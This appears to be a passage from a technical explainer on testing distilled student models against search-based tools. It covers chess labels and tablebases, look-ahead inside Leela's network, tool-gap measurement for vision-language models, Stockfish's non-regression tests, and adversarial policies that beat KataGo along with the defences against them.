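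Test situations should also come from the student's own behaviour, for a reason that a short derivation makes clear. Let V(s) be the expected result if the tool takes over in situation s. Then V(s) equals Q(s, tool's action). If the student acts once instead, the expected value of V in the next situation is Q(s, student's action), so each action lowers V by its regret. Adding up the steps of a game against a fixed opponent gives

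V(start) − student's expected result = expected sum of regrets in the situations the student reaches

An average regret of 0.003 per move adds up to a loss of 0.12 points over a 40-move game, which is not small. This holds only if the tool's values are accurate and the student's own moves led to the test positions. Regret measured in the tool's own games leaves out the effect of covariate shift.

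Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data all boards with features that normally arise only when a pawn is promoted, such as a third queen. On 1,000 ordinary test positions and 1,000 ordinary puzzles, every move the student chose was legal. But in its tournament games, 0.29% of the boards it faced were of the removed kind, and 0.08% of its moves were illegal. If illegal moves occurred independently, about 3% of games with 40 moves by the student would contain one.

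### The ceiling set by the tool's own noise

A tool may give different answers to the same input if it has more time, runs on another computer, or breaks a tie differently. If the labels contain such noise, no student can be expected to match all of them.

To check the labels that Ruoss and colleagues had made with Stockfish 16, Mészáros and colleagues ran Stockfish 17 on 100 ordinary positions. It chose the labelled move in 61 of them with a limit of 50 milliseconds, 63 with 1.5 seconds, and 64 when searching to depth 30. On 1,000 puzzles, where usually only one move is right, it found the solution 98.8% to 99.4% of the time. Agreement was therefore probably lower on ordinary positions because many of them have several good moves.

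Ruoss and colleagues' small student matched the labels 63% of the time. The engine matched them about as often, though the student is hundreds of Elo points weaker. Near the ceiling set by the engine's match rate, this measure can't distinguish a good student from an excellent one. The ceiling is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way because it rests on 100 positions. It also reflects a change of engine version and the labellers' decision to divide the time evenly among the legal moves, as well as noise.

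A cleaner test uses three runs of one version of the tool, two with the budget that produced the labels and one with a much larger budget. Comparing the first two shows how repeatable the labels are. The rate at which either of them matches the third is a reference for the student. If the student matches the large-budget run at that rate, a higher match rate is no longer a useful goal, and regret measured with the larger budget is more informative.

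Noise also inflates regret. Suppose two moves are equally good, and the tool's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The tool prefers the move with the higher estimate. A student that picks between them at random then appears to have an average regret of 0.011 (the standard deviation divided by √π), although its true regret is zero. Engineers can avoid this by using one run of the tool to choose the reference move and a separate run to value both moves.

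A longer search makes a better reference, but it can still be wrong. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that most of the large advantages Stockfish reported for starting positions at depth 10 disappeared in deeper searches, and that the list of the most favourable positions still changed between depths 30 and 40. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of them following a single wrong first move. It found the mate only after the researchers played the correct first move for it. A larger run of the same search can miss what the smaller run missed, so some of the reference answers should come from a different kind of tool.

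### When perfect answers exist

In chess, *endgame tablebases* store the result under best play for every position with up to seven pieces, together with the moves that achieve it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that an engine produces strong moves for any position but usually can't guarantee that they're optimal, while a tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer. Measuring agreement with a tablebase removes both the noise ceiling and the problem of equally good moves.

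Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero. They examined every distinct position from the non-trivial three- and four-piece endings where the choice of move affects the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a strong network and a weak one from early in training, each alone and with a search of 400 simulations. The totals below cover the 20.6 million four-piece positions.

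| Player | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
| Weak network with search | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.003% |

The strong network alone made fewer mistakes than the weak network with search, so in these endings further training reduced mistakes more than adding a 400-simulation search did. Search still removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes. With three pieces on the board, the strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions, and search removed all five.

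These averages combine very different error rates. The strong network's error rate was 0.01% in endings with a rook on each side and 0.44% in endings with a pawn on each side. In endings with a queen against a rook, it was 0.25% overall but about 2% in the drawn positions, which make up only 3.4% of that group.

Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by *decision depth*. In a won position, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate. In a drawn position, it is the length of the longest mate that a wrong move would allow. The network made more mistakes at depths with fewer positions, perhaps because it had seen fewer of them in training, though the researchers did not check the training data. Search corrected every mistake at shallow depths but left some at greater depths.

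In a few positions, searching made the choice worse. In one of them, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 0.356 against 0.348, but its value estimate was higher for the king move. The search chose the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, and chose the pawn move consistently only from about 2,700. An agreement test against the 1,600-simulation search would have counted the network's winning move as an error.

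The study counts every position once, however rarely it occurs in play, so its error rates don't apply directly to real games. It also accepts any move that keeps a win available, so a player could pass without ever winning. Haque (2021), in a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extends the tests to five-piece endings. In other fields, problems small enough to solve exactly can be used for the same kind of test, although a student that does well on them may still fail on larger ones.

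### Look-ahead inside a network

A student network could match a search by memorising patterns or by learning to work through future moves internally. Comparing their outputs on familiar positions may not reveal which it learned. The difference could matter in new positions, where a general procedure should still work but memorised patterns may not.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied one of Leela's networks, which had learned from the results of tree searches but ran without search in their experiments. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The network is a transformer with separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares, so they could test whether the activations for a particular square held information about a later move.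 They focused on the third half-move of the solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

In the first test, they changed the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then copied one square's activations from the changed board into the network's calculation for the original board. Copying the square where the third half-move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

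They also found a link inside the network that often carried information from that later square back to the square of the first move. Setting this one link to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They then trained a small probe to predict the landing square of the third half-move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

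The first two tests are the stronger evidence, since they changed the network's calculation and its answer changed too. Together the tests show that the network uses information about a future move in some difficult positions. They do not show that it compares alternatives as a tree search does. The filtering also kept only 2.5% of the puzzles, and the network solved all of those. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a follow-up on Leela's network, reports evidence that the network looks up to seven half-moves ahead and considers several lines at once, but this behavior varies greatly with the position.

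### Correct moves that later layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, later revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied what the same network does in puzzles it fails. They read out its preferred move after each of its 15 layers by switching off what the later layers would add. In many puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Using filters close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

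The network also showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles, though somewhat weaker ones. A probe could read the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Some of the correct moves in earlier layers may still have been lucky guesses. Sandmann and colleagues checked puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer had the right answer. When they cut the link that Jenner and colleagues had found, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in the same part of the network. They consider 29.9% a lower bound, because the information can travel by other routes.

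The solutions to 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. This suggested that the last layers favour safe play. To test the idea, the researchers adjusted the activations after the second-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Good moves in puzzles are unusually aggressive, so the adjustment might well harm play in ordinary games. Simply reading the network's answer one layer early lowered its tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

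The search that produced the network's training data would have labeled the forgotten puzzles correctly. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on them, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, while the network's median probability for that move was 15.9%. These positions had probably never occurred in training, so the network had applied a preference that usually works to positions where it fails.

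Checking the network's average value estimates for consistency would not have shown that they were wrong. In the forgotten positions, the network gave the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average. Averaging its estimates for the positions one move later, weighted by how likely it was to play each move, gave 23.0%. The two figures were close, but both were far too low. Comparing individual moves was more informative, because in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles the network valued the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose.

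Because the value estimates are better one move later, even a small search recovers many of the lost solutions. The table shows how often the engine played the winning first move under different limits on how many positions it could evaluate.

| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles | Forgotten, policy read one layer early | Solved, policy read one layer early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
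| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The 0% in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. On the solved puzzles, the normal network scored at least 99.98% at every budget. Search added almost nothing there but nearly everything on the forgotten puzzles, although both groups are hard puzzles from the same source. High agreement on the solved puzzles would not have revealed how much the network depended on search for the forgotten ones.

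Evidence that a student looks ahead internally is thus a weak reason to expect it to agree with the tool in new situations, because other parts of the network can override the result. Agreement in one kind of new situation is also weak evidence of agreement in another. Mészáros and colleagues' student matched Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and in 67.7% of puzzles with piece combinations absent from its training data. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, it did so 2.0% of the time, and it chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves only 13.8% of the time. Test sets should therefore contain a separate group for each kind of new situation the student is likely to meet, and another for cases in which the tool's best action is a type the student usually ranks low, such as a sacrifice in chess.

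## Measuring what the tool still adds

The tool gap is how much a system would lose without its tool. Engineers measure it by running the same trained system on the same cases twice, once with the tool and once without it, because agreement alone doesn't show the size of the gap.

Both runs need the same trained weights. Comparing a system trained with the tool to another trained without it mixes the tool's help during use with whatever it contributed during training. Both runs also need the same cases, because then only the cases with a changed outcome add noise to the comparison. If the tool turns r wrong answers into right ones and b right answers into wrong ones, out of n cases, then

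gap = (r − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(r + b) / n, when the gap is small

### Repairs and breakages

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits both r and b by whether the system called the tool. It studies vision-language models that can crop and enlarge part of an image. Making the tool available can change an answer even if the model never calls it, because this adds a description of the tool, called the schema, to the prompt, and the schema may distract the model or happen to help it.

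Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right without the tool. With the tool available, the results might be as follows.

| Result without the tool | Cases | Tool called | Changed after a call | Changed without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 250 | 90 repaired | 10 repaired |
| Right | 600 | 300 | 70 broken | 20 broken |

Ma and colleagues call the four kinds of change call gain (90), schema gain (10), call harm (70) and schema harm (20). The gap is the gains minus the harms:

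(90 + 10 − 70 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.01

The tool changed the outcome of 190 of the 1,000 questions, correcting 100 wrong answers and making 90 right answers wrong. Because these changes nearly cancel, accuracy rises only from 60% to 61%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on the difference, and the tool seems to do nothing when judged by overall accuracy alone. If the engineers could keep the corrections and prevent the new errors, accuracy would be 70%.

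Each of the four terms is a product of three factors, which help locate the problem. The call gain is the share of questions the model gets wrong alone (0.40), times the share of those on which it calls the tool (0.625), times the share of those calls that lead to a right answer (0.36), which comes to 0.09. A low second factor means that the model rarely calls the tool on questions it gets wrong alone. A low third factor means that the tool's output is poor or that the model uses it badly.

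If a system samples its answers at random, some outcomes will differ between two identical runs, which inflates the counts of both repairs and breakages. Running the tool-free version twice provides an estimate of this noise. Ma and colleagues avoided most of it by having the model always choose its most likely next token.

The prompt for the tool-free run also affects the measured gap. Ma and colleagues left the tool's schema out of that prompt. When they kept the schema in but blocked the tool from running, the accuracy of their two models was 5.8 and 13.0 points lower. Using that run as the baseline would have inflated the second model's gap from 8.2 points to 21.2.

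### Crop-and-zoom: most of the improvement came from the model

Of the study's two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, only Qwen3-VL already had specific training with the crop-and-zoom tool. Before the study's own training, the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on six sets of image questions from 48.4% to 42.2% and raised Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 61.2%.

Ma and colleagues then trained both with reinforcement learning, with the tool available and a reward only for correct final answers. They tested each model with and without the tool every 80 updates, over 1,600 updates. At any point in training,

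change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the gap

The comparison sums the absolute value of each part over all of training. The change in the gap made up 30% of the total for the first model and 22% for the second. The second model's gap also changed in the wrong direction, because accuracy improved faster without the tool than with it.

A control run supports the same point more directly. By the end of training, the models' accuracy without the tool had reached 63.6% and 68.1%. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool, it reached 64.4% and 67.8%. Unlike Tool-to-Self, this training gave the models no incentive to reproduce the tool's output, and they seem to have improved just by practicing on the questions.

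The models learned to use the tool more safely. Breakages fell steadily in both, while repairs levelled off in the first model and declined in the second, partly because a better model leaves fewer and harder failures to repair. As training went on, tool calls succeeded more often on the questions each model had failed at the start, but hardly more often on the questions it still failed without the tool.

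A small gap can also mean that the model uses a good tool badly. On three of the six test sets, the first model failed 370 questions both before and after training, and still failed them with the tool available. It didn't call the tool on 271 of them. Ma and colleagues inspected 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the 99 questions where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region in 52 and misread a good crop in 37. In the other 10, the target was still too hard to make out. Removing the tool because the gap is small would rule out these repairs, though nobody has shown how to achieve them. An extra reward for correct answers that used the tool led the first model to call it more, which increased both repairs and breakages. The study covers one tool and two fairly small models, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

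### How the gap depends on the task

MuZero learns a model of how each environment responds to actions and searches inside that model. Hamrick and colleagues, whose MuZero agents kept most of their performance when run without search after training, also separated two uses of search during training: producing training targets and choosing actions. The table gives median scores across their eight tasks as a share of the full agent's performance.

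| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for targets) | 46.7% |
| Actions during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and actions in use | 100% |

Only Acrobot and 9-by-9 Go gained strongly from search at test time. Even Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that seems to require planning, did not. In a separate experiment on the seven tasks other than Go, search at test time added a median of 7.4 percentage points.

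More search did not reliably help. With 625 simulations per action, many times the number used in training, the median score on those seven tasks was 4.7 points below the normal agent's. Errors in the learned model probably build up as the search goes deeper. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator improved scores by only about 2 points.

The gap also depends on the kind of search. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. Breadth-first search tries every action in turn, including those the agent's policy rarely chose, and the agent's value estimates for those actions were unreliable. A gap measured with one search procedure is therefore weak evidence of the gap with another.

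One reason to keep a search is that it may help in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then testing them on a different kind of maze. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt performance beyond that. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but these agents still scored well below an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

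The gap remains large in chess. Ruoss and colleagues entered two other systems in their tournament, AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor) and Leela Chess Zero, each in three versions. One plays the policy network's top move, one evaluates every legal move with the value network, and one runs 400 MCTS simulations.

| System | Policy network | Value network | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
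| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. Without search, AlphaZero would score about 1.8 points in 100 games against its full version, and Leela about 3.7. The margins of error on the ratings are 16 to 25 Elo, too small to matter here. Both gaps are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo, though that figure comes from a different game and a much longer search.

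The choice of opponents also changes the gap. In games against bots on Lichess, Leela's policy network rated 2224 and the version with search rated 2620, a gap of 396 points compared with 566 in the tournament. On puzzles, the same search raised the share solved from 88.6% to 99.6%. Engineers should therefore measure the gap on the cases and against the opponents the system will face.

### Comparing at equal compute

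A 400-simulation search needs up to 400 network evaluations per move, while the policy network alone needs one. Comparing their performance shows what happens if the search is switched off. It doesn't show that search is a good use of the compute, because the same amount might have been used to run a larger network, or to generate several answers and vote among them. A fair test gives the version without search the same compute per decision. It should also count training compute, which can replace some of the search.

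Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search adds to trained networks. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and he saved each at many points in training. On the largest board, he also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. For each level of strength, he looked for the combinations of training compute and compute per move that reached it with the least compute.

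Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute per move. The exchange continued down to a search of a single position, which is the network playing alone. More generally, cutting compute per move by a factor of k requires multiplying training compute by about

k^(log 10 / log 15) = k^0.85

A hundredfold cut takes about 50 times the training.

Whether this pays depends on how often the system runs. Let T be the original training compute and c the compute per move. Ten times the training costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of c on every move, so it breaks even after

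9T / (14c/15) ≈ 9.6 · T/c moves

If the original training used as much compute as a million searched moves, the system has to play 9.6 million moves before it saves as much compute as the extra training used.

Jones had expected that a given improvement would take much less extra compute during play than during training, since a search only has to solve the current position while training has to improve play across all positions. The measured trade-off is closer to even than that argument suggests, but training compute still has to be spread over many moves.

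The rate comes from small Hex boards, where his best networks matched perfect play, so it may not hold for harder games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, which makes his finding about training compute more credible. On a task like the factoring game, where the computation needed grows quickly with problem size, extra training probably can't replace search for long.

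### Stockfish without its handwritten evaluation

Chess engine developers have removed a major tool and published the resulting loss in performance. Stockfish searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. For years, experts wrote and tuned that function's rules by hand. In August 2020, the developers added a small, fast neural network called NNUE to do the same job. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network in Stockfish 16 was trained on value estimates from an earlier version that used human heuristics, so this was distillation.

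At first the developers used the network to score positions where the two sides had roughly equal material, and kept the handwritten rules for lopsided ones. The rules were less accurate but faster, and speed mattered more in positions that were already nearly decided. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, reports that this hybrid gained 20 Elo in 2020.

By 2023 the gain had almost gone. The developers' message accompanying the change, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, reports three matches of 100,000 games each between the engine without the rules and the engine with them:

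| Match | Elo change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.35 | ±1.1 |
| 2 | −1.74 | ±1.0 |
| 3 | −1.70 | ±0.9 |

The developers accepted the small but real loss because the rules made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and they no longer thought that code worth maintaining. They also expected the loss to shrink in longer games. With only 1,000 games per match, the margin of error would have been about ±11 Elo, too wide to distinguish a loss of 2 from a gain of 5.

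An engine using only the rules was about 250 Elo weaker than one with the network, according to Stockfish's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A tool can be far worse than its student and still help when the two are combined, because in a few positions it is better or, as in this case, faster.

Stockfish's developers deleted the handcrafted rules from the development version by mid-July 2023, and version 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without them. A commit of 13 July 2023, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023), cleaned up after the removal, and Stockfish's announcement of 16.1 states that "this release marks the removal of the traditional handcrafted evaluation". The Chessprogramming wiki instead names version 16, which came out on 30 June 2023, and the passage from Stockfish's wiki gives August 2023.

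Version 16.1 also gained a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which the rules had still been evaluating. The developers replaced the part of the engine that judges a single position but kept the search, which explores continuations. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, the engine can examine over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware.

### How a non-regression test works

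Stockfish's developers normally test a removal with a *non-regression test*, which checks that a change doesn't weaken the engine by more than a small, fixed amount. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires one for every simplification that affects play, even a one-line change. The engine without the feature plays the engine with it and has to pass twice, first in fast games (10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move) and then in slower ones (60 seconds plus 0.6).

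The method is the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses about the true change in strength. For Stockfish's removals, these are a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25. After each batch of games, the program updates the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log( probability of the results if the change is +0.25 / probability if it is −1.75 )

The test stops with a pass when the LLR reaches 2.94 and with a fail when it reaches −2.94. The threshold is log(0.95/0.05), which limits the chances of a wrong pass and a wrong fail to about 5% each. The SPRT's thresholds allow for repeated checks. Checking an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first good result would pass harmful changes far more often than the test's stated error rate.

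Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the testing program scores games in pairs, which gives more information than treating every game separately. Typically, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours. The test's bounds are in *normalised Elo*, which divides the advantage by how much results vary from game to game, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games end in draws.

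Treating the LLR as a random walk gives the chance that a removal passes one test, if its true effect is d points of normalised Elo:

P(pass) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−2.94 · (d + 0.75)))

| True effect d | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| +0.25 | 95% |
| 0 | 90% |
| −0.50 | 68% |
| −0.75 | 50% |
| −1.75 | 5% |

The developers warn in their guide that a removal that makes no difference can still fail the test, which happens one time in ten. The test also passes a removal that loses half a point about two times in three, so a long series of small removals can add up to a noticeable loss. A team also needs occasional matches against a much older version to catch that loss.

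The three matches that tested removing the handwritten evaluation measured losses of 4.62, 3.72 and 3.95 normalised Elo. Even with the smallest loss, the removal would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of passing. The developers measured the loss with fixed-length matches and decided that simpler code was worth it, but they did not establish that the rules were useless.

The number of games a test needs depends on how clear the evidence is. A simplification from August 2025, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025), did well enough to pass its fast test after 16,352 games. A change with no effect needs about 190,000 games on average, by the random-walk approximation. The two tests in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), where wins and losses were almost equal, took 203,424 and 253,488 games.

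Weaker engines can use wider bounds, which make tests much shorter. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests −3 to 1 for the top 30 engines and −10 to 0 for those outside the top 200. Teams outside chess can run the same kind of test on paired cases, counting repairs and breakages instead of wins and losses. They first have to decide how large a drop in performance they would accept.

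### When a call is worth its price

The acceptable loss depends on what errors and calls cost. Let g be the net gain per call, which is repairs minus breakages divided by the number of calls. Let L be the cost of an error and c the price of a call, including the cost of waiting for it. Then the tool is worth keeping while

g · L > c

In the example with 1,000 questions, the model called the tool 550 times and ended up with 10 more right answers, so g is 10/550, or about 0.018. If an error costs $2 and a call costs $0.05, each call saves about $0.036 on average, which is less than it costs. The tool would be worth calling if an error cost more than $2.75.

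That conclusion is uncertain because the 95% margin on the 10 extra right answers is about ±27, and the tool needs 14 extra right answers to break even. Reducing the margin to ±4 per 1,000 would take nearly 50,000 questions. Averaging over all the questions also hides a large difference between two groups. Suppose that 200 of the images contain small print.

| Images | Calls | Repaired | Broken | Value per call before its price |
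|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print (200) | 180 | 75 | 8 | $0.74 |
| Other (800) | 370 | 25 | 82 | −$0.31 |
| All (1,000) | 550 | 100 | 90 | $0.04 |

The tool is worth about 15 times its price on small print, but it would be harmful on the other images even if it were free. Dropping it altogether would save $27.50 in calls and give up $134 of benefit on the small print. The engineers should confirm this split on new cases, because anyone who tries enough ways of grouping the data will find one where the tool seems to help.

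The average can also mislead about how much to use the tool. In Braun's chess tests, the first 100 searches per move added 798 Elo, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. The rule should apply to each increase in the budget separately, because a search that is worth running may still run for too long.

Some of the overhead of keeping a tool doesn't depend on the number of calls. If this fixed overhead is F over a period with N calls, the tool is worth keeping when N · (g · L − c) > F. Stockfish's handwritten rules were faster than the network in the positions where the engine used them, and they still added about 2 Elo, so they would have been worth keeping if F were zero. The developers dropped them because of the work of maintaining the code, which is part of F.

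Errors also differ in cost, and a rare, expensive one can outweigh all the rest. Suppose a tool repairs one $10,000 error in every 10,000 calls. It is then worth $1 per call, 20 times its price of $0.05. But a test of 1,000 calls has about a 90% chance of containing no such error, in which case the tool would look worthless. If n calls produce no repairs, the true repair rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To justify dropping the tool, n has to exceed 3L/c, where L is the cost of the error and c is the price per call. In this example, that means 600,000 calls without a repair.

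## Looking for failures that average agreement hides

A student can pass every test and still fail in situations that the tests happened to miss. If it fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound of 3/n from the previous section is the value of p at which a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

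After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail 300 times a day. Lowering this upper bound to one failure a day takes 3 million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 billion. If one of the n tests fails, the bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

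The tests also have to be independent. If errors tend to persist for many moves within a game, 10,000 positions from 200 games are closer to 200 tests, and 3/200 is 1.5%.

The bound holds only for cases that arise in the same way as the tests did. If conditions change but no situation becomes more than w times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w, so the bound becomes 3w/n. With w = 10, the system above could fail 3,000 times a day. An opponent who chooses the situations isn't limited to any particular w. If a student loses from only one position in a billion, an opponent who knows how to reach that position can win every game.

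Engineers therefore have to look for failures directly. They can search for inputs that cause one, or try to prove that none exists.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Some searches for failures need no training. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack on models that continue sequences of game moves. At each turn, the attacker plays the legal move that makes the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply. An attacker could instead look for positions where a student distilled from an engine has high regret.

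Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play and tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero does. The attacking program, the *adversary*, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but not read the weights, and its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

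The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It tricked the network into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After its last move, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. A small search of 32 visits (simulations) per move stopped the trick from working.

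Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another. It used about 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a different weakness, which search did not fix. These are its results against KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
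|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary is a weak player, and one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it.

### What the network misjudged

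In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. The adversary led KataGo to build a large group that formed a loop, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, someone who had played for a few months might have found a move that saved the group.

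KataGo's creator David Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network evaluates a group by something like moving along it in every direction and adding up the liberties. This count stops when it reaches the ends of a group, but on a loop it continues and counts the same liberties again. Suppose a circular group has 6 liberties and is in a race to capture a surrounding group that has 8. It will usually lose, but going round the loop twice gives a count of 12, which makes the race look won. Wu estimated that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training did little to push the network towards a better one.

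Wu's account is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone that broke the loop, and found that a few channels deep in the network responded very differently. This fits Wu's account but doesn't establish which calculation goes wrong. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

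An ordinary test would probably have missed it, because such groups are so rare in natural games.

### Why more search helped only partly

Search made KataGo harder to beat. A Go expert among the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and reran the search from that position with larger budgets.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
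|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the games) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against up to 131,072 and set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it, compared with 6.4 in games at the lower search budget. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

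This happens because the search relies on the network's own probabilities and values. If the network wrongly rates the circular group as safe, its values stay wrong along the line until the capture is close. If the network also gives each move in the line a probability of 0.1, a search that simply follows these probabilities reaches the end of a six-move line about once in a million simulations, and the end of an eight-move line about once in 100 million. A real search shifts its visits as values change, but here the values barely change until the search is near the end of the line.

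A search guided by the student therefore shares the student's blind spots and is not an independent check. In many of these positions, KataGo's network would have agreed with its search while both were wrong, so no measure of their agreement could have revealed the failure.

A separately trained program isn't necessarily an independent check either. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against the Go program Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, at settings where even the best humans almost never beat either program. A researcher, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. An independent check has to come from a different kind of tool or, in this case, a human player.

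### Defences, and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against a network using 4,096 visits.

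In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence further and tried two others. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

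| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
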